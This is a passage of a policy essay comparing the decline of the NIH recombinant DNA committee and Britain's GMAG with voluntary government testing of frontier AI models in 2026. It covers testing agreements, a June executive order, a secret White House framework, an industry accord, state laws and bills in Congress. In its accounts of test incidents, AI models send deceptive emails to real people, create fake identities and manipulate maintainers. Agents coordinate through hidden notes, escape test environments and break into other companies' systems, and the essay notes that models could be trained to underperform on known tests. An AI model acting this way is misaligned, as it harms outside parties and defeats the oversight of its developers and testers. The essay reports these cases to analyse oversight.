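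This explanation is weakest for laboratories and factories. No federal agency took over oversight of most of the laboratory work that NIH exempted. The FDA looked at how companies made medicines, but the workplace-safety agency did not settle its position on factories until 1986, at least two years after the committee had stopped reviewing them.

NIH's reluctance helps to explain that gap, and it probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. Fredrickson encouraged the committee to review companies' plans as a public service until other agencies, above all the FDA, were ready to do it. He also told the members in 1980 that NIH must not become a regulator, and Varmus said much the same in 1996. NIH never wanted to police industry, so it needed only a modest excuse to stop. It had very good evidence to justify stopping for laboratory work, but for factory work it had only half-finished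 arrangements elsewhere.

### What happened in Britain

A comparison with Britain helps show how much it mattered that the American rules were voluntary. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) began work in 1976. Much like the RAC, it examined proposals from laboratories, assessed the hazards and recommended precautions. Laboratories had no specific legal duty to submit anything until 1 August 1978, according to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament.

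From then on, anyone planning to make engineered organisms, whether at a company or a university, had to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator. GMAG's advice was not legally binding, but inspectors used it to judge whether employers were meeting their general duty to keep people safe, according to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. The executive could prosecute employers that failed in this duty.

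The 1978 duty had one large gap, because it covered making an organism but not using it afterwards. Companies notified the authorities of large-scale production voluntarily until new regulations came into force on 1 November 1989. A British company that ran a dangerous plant still risked prosecution under the general safety law, so its position differed from that of an American company that ignored the Guidelines. But the clearest comparison between the two countries is for laboratory work.

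British companies, like American ones, worried about trade secrets. In December 1977 GMAG adopted a special procedure, initially for six months, for proposals that were particularly sensitive commercially. If the chairman agreed that a proposal needed it, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see the papers. The members nominated by the Trades Union Congress abstained from the vote, and Hansard records that they had still not signed a month later. The members who represented laboratory workers could therefore miss the most sensitive proposals. The RAC had the same problem when some of its members refused to attend closed sessions.

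There is little direct evidence of how well British companies complied. Taylor called the voluntary arrangements for large-scale work successful, but was secretary to the official committee that advised on them.

Britain loosened its controls too, at roughly the same pace. According to Hansard (1980), GMAG's guidelines took a new form on 1 January 1980, the same month as one of NIH's major revisions, and the group was reviewing them again by July. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984) compared the United States with Britain, France, West Germany, Switzerland and Japan, and found that most recombinant DNA research was by then done at the lowest level of physical containment. Britain's requirements for making insulin and interferon were lower than the American ones.

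Britain then abolished GMAG. The minister who announced this said the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard, *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). The members' terms ended on 29 February 1984, and a new committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over. In UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, Geoffrey Karny interpreted the change as a decision that the risks of genetic engineering were not unusual enough to need a separate body.

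The voluntary status of the American rules therefore cannot by itself explain why they loosened. Rules without much legal force could be very strict in practice if companies chose to respect them, as in Japan. The Japanese guidelines formally bound only government-funded research, yet companies still needed government permission to grow cultures of more than 20 litres, and by about 1983 only six had obtained it.

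The British case is less useful for deciding whether evidence of safety or commercial interests caused the committee's decline. Union members on GMAG had pressed for caution, and Wright argues that concern about foreign competition overcame their objections after 1978 and brought British policy back into line with American policy. But scientists in both countries were also reading the same reassuring studies, so the two countries would have moved together under either explanation.

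The legal duty did affect how much the government still knew. In the early 1980s British laboratories had to give notice before starting any work above the lowest risk category, and inspectors visited laboratories working in the top two categories. In the United States most experiments were exempt, and NIH had stopped asking universities for a description of every project.

Britain could also build on its law later. The 1989 regulations made notification compulsory for large-scale work and required 90 days' notice before anyone released an engineered organism. They also relaxed the rules for companies using low-risk organisms in factories, which no longer had to give notice of each use but still had to tell the government about the work in a yearly report afterwards.

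### Was it a decline?

Walters thought the committee had essentially completed the task set at Asilomar by about 1982 and that local institutions could handle the little that remained, so he would not have called the early years a decline. He estimated that Asilomar and the committee together had delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most, and thought much of this caution was justified given what people knew at the time.

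Walters had served on the committee he was defending, but he seems to be right about laboratory research. The scientists at Asilomar wanted temporary precautions while they learned how dangerous the work was. They learned that most of it was not very dangerous, and the committee voted to drop most of the precautions, which was better than requiring P3 containment for all work with chicken genes until 2019.

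NIH gave up reviewing factories before anyone had fully replaced its reviews, so "completed" is too generous a word for that work. Field tests went to agencies better equipped to judge them, so "transferred" is more accurate there. "Decline" best describes what happened in gene therapy, which the committee took on after its original task was nearly over. The committee lost its power over gene therapy trials while new kinds were still arriving. By 2019 NIH had a better case that the field had matured, though American trials of CRISPR editing in patients were only just beginning.

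Some of the committee's work has no successor:

- **Public questioning before a novel trial.** No national panel now does this in an open meeting.
- **Public review of results across trials.** Under the 1997 rules the committee was to go through the data that investigators sent to NIH each year. The FDA can compare trials, but it does so largely in private.
- **An outside look at a company's contained work.** For a harmless strain with no federal money behind it and no product near the market, only a local ordinance would now require one.
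- **A standing national forum.** NExTRAC filled this role until its last meeting in September 2025.

In 2000, Walters thought the FDA alone would be enough if the aim was to get products to market quickly, but that a more open process, closer to the RAC's, was needed if informing the public and protecting patients mattered just as much. He thought the early RAC was a good model for other new fields, such as transplanting animal organs into people, but saw good reasons to separate such a body from the agency that funded the research. It might report to a Cabinet secretary or to an independent agency. Because the new body would have no grants to withhold, Congress would have to give it the legal powers over companies that NIH never received.

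## How does voluntary government testing of frontier AI models work?

The American and British bodies that test frontier AI models have no legal power over the companies that build them. Developers voluntarily let these bodies examine models before release, much as companies once agreed to follow the NIH Guidelines.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models with their developers before release and shares information with the public about what the models can do. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By June 2026 it had become the federal government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo.

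The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It also began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name and dropped the word in 2025. Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model, fine it for refusing, or block a release.

Pre-deployment testing usually has two parts. Testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. They also try to get around the safeguards that should stop it from helping with such things. Both parts require access that only the developer can give: the model before its release, enough time to test it, and often a version with some of the safeguards switched off.

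### Who has agreed to testing

CAISI relies on agreements with individual companies. In the first two, made in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for the public to see how the testing went and did not cover other leading developers.

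In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced three more testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

| Company | Position on American government testing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Agreements since August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Agreements announced in May 2026 |
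| Meta | Still outside in late June 2026; accepted a White House review framework that August |

Meta held out longest against government review. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that on 24 June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Meta had apparently released all its models up to then without that review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August Meta attended a White House meeting where the companies present accepted a new framework for reviewing models. It is unclear whether Meta has also signed a testing agreement with CAISI, which is a separate step.

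CAISI's position has become less secure. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported a White House directive curbing the unit. Gizmodo considered the timing poor because officials were growing more worried that AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

### A British test in July 2026

UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026 help show what government testers do, partly because something went wrong. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack.

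Testers have good reason to turn the filters off, because when a model fails to carry out an attack with the filters on, they cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. The difference matters, since users may later find a way around the filter.

During the tests, the models targeted real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software projects and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service.

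The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. Anthropic's model took 17 of the actions, but this is weak evidence that it was the more dangerous one, since a single bad run could have produced many of them. The researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring, which changed its testing but not the models. It also published which models had misbehaved, how often and in what way, although this reflected badly on its precautions. A company that ran the same test privately could have withheld all of this information.

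### The order of June 2026

The American government's interest in testing grew quickly in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced that a model called Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. The company held back a full release and shared the model with about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. When Anthropic proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

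President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts this history and describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back.

The signed order, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

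The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects the government's secret networks, consults other officials and then decides which models meet the threshold.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the partners can use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

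The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing one. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

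Four weeks before the order, the Commerce Department had announced agreements on testing frontier models before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked these when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order did go further than the agreements, since it set a fixed review window and brought in an intelligence agency with its own secret tests.

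### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary tests were ready, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

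The next day the White House briefed companies on the framework. It does not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies will get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders know about it only from leaks, and Nolan gives the fullest account.

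Suppose a company has almost finished a new model in December 2026 and plans to sell access to it without letting anyone download it. The company asks the government whether the model is covered. A covered model is reportedly a closed model that has state-of-the-art abilities and presents national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art abilities" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. The company therefore cannot determine for itself whether its model is covered, and the tests that decide this may be classified.

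If the model is covered, the company can give it to the government for up to 30 days. The government wants a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency in charge. The model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the company's employees have limited use of it. After the review, the company releases the model to trusted partners and then to the public.

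The officials might find that the model can break into banks' computer systems. They can tell the company, which can delay the launch or add safeguards, but the order gives them no power to require either. A company that skipped the whole process would not violate the order.

If the company had planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the model would apparently have fallen outside the framework. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take it back. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have little reason to submit them to the NSA. American testers can download these models without any agreement, but only once they are public.

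Some smaller American developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. These developers are also unsure whether they could submit their own models for testing.

### How voluntary is it?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that the government was putting together behind closed doors. The order's text suggests otherwise, but some evidence supports him. The White House opposed wider sharing of Mythos Preview before the order was issued. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

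A developer that ignored the reviewers' objections would therefore be taking a real risk. But this kind of pressure depends on what officials care about at the time, so companies cannot know in advance what will trigger it, and the public has no assurance that officials will use it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, also criticized the secrecy, although unlike Thierer it worries about too little control rather than too much. It argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

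The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because published hacking tests might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on known questions. Neither reason justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can check the result. Liu proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to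 publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist yet.

This would be a clear improvement, and it answers the argument from secrecy, because the outside assessors could see classified material. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers. An extra assessor would also take time, and the government has only 30 days.

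The Congressional Research Service raises more practical doubts. Thirty days may be too short to find the important risks, and major developers may decline to take part. The order provided no new money, so it is unclear who will pay for the technical work. A government collection of sensitive details about the most powerful models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### Trouble before the review starts

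The framework applies to models that are nearly ready to launch, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies or their contractors were testing models.

The OpenAI incident began in early May. Agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software. The notes developed into something like a message board, where the agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. OpenAI's researchers described this at a security conference in August, according to Nolan. One agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

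According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach.

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the outside firm involved in that test, said the cause was a badly configured test environment, the same kind of mistake as in the Anthropic cases. It stressed that the model had not broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test system).

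The distinction is fair, because a human error in setting up a test is easier to correct than a model's ability to escape from a properly sealed one. But Irregular's explanation covers only how the model reached the internet, not why it then broke into a stranger's computer.

A government review in the last month before launch would come too late to prevent incidents like these. If the review took place earlier, the model could change a great deal before release and the results might no longer apply. The reported limits on employees' access help a little, but only for those 30 days. The framework does not apply when a company uses a powerful model internally for months beforehand, or when it decides never to release the model.

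### The accord of September 2026

The incidents led to a second set of promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

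The accord is two pages long and gives government testers no role. The companies promised to check themselves and to pay outsiders to check them, through four layers described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

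| Layer | What the company promises | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
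| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee all of this, using independent directors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical risks, and it applies during training as well as just before release. The worst incidents of the summer happened before that final stage. If the companies keep their promises, the accord could do more than a 30-day review.

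The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

The auditors are the most promising part, but each company hires its own, and no deadline requires an auditor to finish an audit. A company could therefore meet every December deadline even if no one outside the company had examined a model.

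The White House has also begun to ask for incident reports. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

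### What the law requires

American states and the European Union do impose some binding duties. The table lists the main ones for the largest developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, covers the details for California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Government test before release? |
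|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Evaluate the company's own models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No |

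None of these laws requires a developer to give the government a model before releasing it. European officials can evaluate a model themselves, but a company can release it without waiting for them. The laws mostly require companies to write down their safety plans and report when something goes wrong. They still guarantee more than the White House accord can, because a company that breaks them can be fined. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, which is very little for the companies covered, all of which have over $500 million in yearly revenue.

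California's law has been in force the longest of the state laws. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

Ordinary law applies as well. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs allege that it broke a state law against computer intrusion, and argue that it is not excused because the agent acted on its own. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market launch that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from its chatbots. A large award of damages might do more than any of the voluntary schemes to make companies test carefully, but it would come only after someone had been harmed.

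### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stricter state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. They differ in how far they would go:

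- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, and not inside the national security services.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

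The MONITOR Act would change the present system most directly, by barring companies from releasing a model while the government was still unsure about it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might be more useful against incidents like OpenAI's, because they would already be on site when a test went wrong.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus had been "elusive" and that technical progress had overtaken the House's earlier proposals. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

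## How far does the comparison between the committee and AI testing hold?

Unless Congress acts, government testing of frontier AI models will stay voluntary, as the RAC's review of companies did. The committee's history suggests an argument that such testing cannot last:

1. Review without legal force lasts only while companies gain from taking part.
2. That gain shrinks when the commercial stakes rise or the threat of a new law fades.
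3. Government testing of frontier models has no legal force.
4. Therefore the testing will become marginal unless a law supports it.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that AI companies' financial stakes are rising or that the threat of a law is fading. The stakes are plainly rising, but the threat of a law has grown during 2026, with new state laws and three proposals in Congress. For now, the argument therefore depends mainly on the financial stakes.

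### Who has compared the two before

Many writers have compared genetic engineering with AI, but most look at the Asilomar conference rather than the committee's later dealings with companies.

The most detailed comparison, and one of the oldest, is Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which examined whether the scientists of 1975 had faced the same difficulties that made work on AI safety look unpromising. They had faced several of them. The danger was fairly new and hard to reason about, and nobody could safely get much feedback on whether the precautions worked. But Grace found two large differences. Many leading biologists were worried about their own field, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that scientists could already do, rather than dangers 15 or more years away.

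Both differences have since narrowed. AI scientists were among those who called for a ban on "superintelligence" in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). By the summer of 2026, AI models had broken into real companies' computers.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that it resembles "all these examples, and none of them". Vermeer thinks the genetic engineering model would suit AI best if dangerous systems became easy to build. However, biologists broadly agreed that their research carried meaningful risks, and AI researchers have no such agreement. Vermeer's history goes from Asilomar to the first gene-edited babies but omits the RAC's decline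 and most of what happened once companies became involved.

*Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the most direct comparison with the committee. It suggests that boards reviewing AI research could borrow their organisation and risk levels from the RAC and the local biosafety committees. But it expresses doubt that such boards would appear through "soft law" (rules without legal force) alone, because it is unclear who would risk setting up the first one.

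Other writers reject Asilomar as a model. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise a 2017 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre, where the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drew up 23 voluntary principles for AI. They argue that such meetings strengthen industry's control by letting the people who build a technology decide what the public debate is about. They also report that many organisers of the 1975 meeting attended a follow-up in 2000, where participants agreed that the original approach no longer worked because opinion had become too polarised and commercial conflicts of interest had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

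The fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in 2025 brought similar criticism. Shobita Parthasarathy told a session on Asilomar and AI that the conference had taught scientists to treat public controversies as technical problems (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025). In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually made the public distrust them.

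These objections apply only partly to government testing, because public officials examine the models. But the companies still decide whether to take part, and the public has almost no say.

Asilomar has defenders too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits Asilomar's containment rules with decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record is weak evidence for the rules because, as Grace points out, the dangers appear to have been close to non-existent. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the first NIH Guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. But NIH could take away most of those scientists' grants, a sanction that AI testers lack.

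*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses the same history to support industry guidelines backed by a few well-chosen laws. It says industry had already adopted many good practices by the time formal rules arrived, but there was hardly any industry in 1976.

None of these works appears to compare the RAC's dealings with companies to the testing of frontier models by CAISI and UK AISI. The four-step argument above and the table below are therefore new, and specialists have not yet had a chance to criticise them.

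### Do companies take part only while they gain?

Some voluntary restraint has worked without penalties. Biologists everywhere observed the pause of 1974, although it meant giving up experiments they wanted to do. Grace says that companies apparently always followed the Guidelines because of social pressure, and did so more rigorously than most universities because they had more money for safety. There is too little evidence to be that confident, since almost nobody checked whether companies complied.

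The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked at six attempts to govern a technology from within and ranked Asilomar as one of the two most successful. The other was the effort by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe that effort less favourably in *We've Been Here Before*. Some physicists refused to withhold their results, and nobody could make them. Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the journals, took it as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take nuclear fission seriously.

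The 1974 pause is also a poor guide to how AI companies will behave. It lasted only about seven months, and very few people were doing the work. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that scientists could more or less keep things under control because the field was so small, and that it was hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar happening again. Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in that only a handful of companies build the strongest models, but those companies compete directly for customers.

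The claim about gain is more useful if gains are limited to sales, legal protection and official goodwill. It then predicts that companies will leave when the delay and expense outweigh those benefits. If a good reputation and a clear conscience also counted as gains, the claim would be true of nearly everything companies do voluntarily and would predict nothing.

The RAC's history only partly supports even this version. Companies began to bypass the committee for field tests once the EPA could give them legal permission, which the RAC could not. But NIH itself ended the factory reviews by 1984; companies had not withdrawn from them.

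AI testing could end in the same way, with the government losing interest while companies are still willing. A White House directive reportedly curbed CAISI in June 2026, weeks after three more companies had agreed to its tests. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary arrangements, such as AI companies' promises to the Biden administration to label AI-generated content, depend on political continuity. The next administration left the status of those promises unclear.

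### Higher stakes and weaker threats

Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, thinks commercial stakes are decisive. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), a report on the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, he argues that it is too late to do much to restrict a technology once large financial interests are involved, and that AI has already reached this point. He adds that Paul Berg was horrified to discover, a few weeks before the 1975 conference, that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on gene splicing. If this had become public, the scientists' rules would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

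The regulation of field tests is evidence against the strong form of Cobb's claim, because the EPA used an old pesticide law to require permits when companies were already eager to sell.

High stakes can also make a review more attractive. Lilly had more to lose than almost any other company when it applied to make insulin, and it gave the committee more information than anyone else is known to have given. An AI company that wants banks and hospitals to trust its model might reason the same way.

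Competition turns high stakes into a reason to leave a voluntary scheme. A 30-day review does a company little harm if its rivals wait too, but it could do great harm if one of them skips the review and launches first. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, argues that guidelines work better when every company has an incentive to follow them, and that this is harder to achieve in AI, where some guidelines would hurt profits. Marchant still prefers soft law to the alternatives, partly because statutes are poorly suited to a technology that changes quickly. Fredrickson made much the same case for the NIH Guidelines. Both arguments are weaker where companies are free to ignore the rules.

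Voluntary restraint has failed once in AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to Vermeer, even many of the people who signed the letter ignored it. One of them, Elon Musk, started an AI company. But a six-month pause would have burdened developers far more than giving testers access to a finished model for 30 days, so this failure is only weak evidence that voluntary testing would fail.

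The claim about the threat of law seems plausible. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, writes that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Fear of lawsuits can have a similar effect. On the last night of the 1975 conference, another law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

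It is much harder to show that compliance falls when the threat of legislation goes away. The bills to regulate genetic engineering were effectively dead by 1980, but the number of companies registering with NIH kept growing. The industry was also growing, so the share that complied may have fallen without anyone noticing.

The timing fits better for AI, because the companies that joined in 2026 did so while the administration was becoming more worried about safety. If officials turn to other problems, these companies will have less reason to stay.

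### The two cases side by side

The table compares the RAC's voluntary scheme for companies at its height with the testing of frontier models now.

| | RAC and companies, about 1980 | Government testing of AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be compelled to take part | No company without NIH money | No developer |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None in the United States or Britain, though officials can apply pressure |
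| Who pays for the research | Mostly NIH at first, then increasingly companies | Mostly private investors and customers |
| What reviewers examine | A written proposal, and occasionally a factory | The model itself |
| How the scheme protects trade secrets | Closed meetings; companies can take their papers back | Secure computers; some tests are classified |
| What the public can see | The rules, but not companies' applications | Some test results, but not the White House framework |
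| Reviewers' main weakness | No expert in industrial fermentation until 1981 | In the American framework, no outside check on the officials' judgement |
| Main reasons to take part | Lawsuits, the threat of a law, public nervousness, the need for FDA approval | Lawsuits, the threat of a law, customers' trust, pressure from the White House |
| A regulator ready to take over | The FDA for medicines; other agencies undecided | None at federal level |

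The committee and AI testing are most alike in lacking formal power to compel privately funded companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that no institution can compel a frontier AI laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a model. This is true of the formal rules for testing in the United States, but it understates what the government can do. The administration reportedly made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models, and NIH never had that kind of influence over a company it did not fund.

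NIH did have a source of power that the testing institutes lack, which was its funding of most of the early research. It could make nearly every biologist in the country follow its rules, and companies hired those biologists. Later it reached companies' gene therapy trials through the hospitals that ran them. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats this as a key difference, because academic scientists did most of the early gene splicing while most AI developers work for private companies. Vermeer, by contrast, lists private leadership as a similarity between the two fields. Both can be right, since companies' share of the research grew over time. But the RAC got its authority in the earlier period, when academic scientists did most of the work, and AI testing has never had such a period.

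The government could try to gain similar leverage over AI companies by refusing to buy services from any that avoided testing. But a company with enough private customers could turn down a government contract, while few university biologists could turn down an NIH grant.

#### Reading a proposal and testing a model

The institutes can test a model directly, which gives them a large advantage over the committee. The RAC judged what applicants wrote, so it could miss whatever they left out, as it nearly did with a nerve toxin. A tester with access to a model can test whether it is able to break into a bank's computer systems, even if the developer never mentioned that ability.

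This also reduces a bias that Grace found among the scientists of the 1970s, who tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's plan, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. AI developers who test their own models may well explain away their worries too.

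Testers still depend on the developer for access and time, and they can find only what they look for. Testing can also cause harm itself, a risk the committee did not run by reading applications such as Lilly's. In July 2026, UK AISI's tests led two models to send deceptive emails to real people.

The main problem with expertise in the American framework is the lack of an outside check. The independent assessors that the Federation of American Scientists suggests would help, but arranging them would be harder than finding the fermentation expert the RAC lacked.

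#### Trade secrets and the public

The RAC kept companies' applications secret but published the rules it judged them by. Under the White House framework, the rules are secret too. This probably suits developers, who already guard their methods closely. The Harvard International Review notes, for example, that OpenAI gave few details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

Aidinoff and Kaiser draw a warning from the history of nuclear secrecy. After the Second World War, the United States treated whole categories of nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Some of this secrecy was justified, but the system grew until it blocked legitimate research, and officials used it to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence. A set of secret hacking tests is very far from such a system, but the danger is that officials will find it convenient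 to classify more of the process than the tests require.

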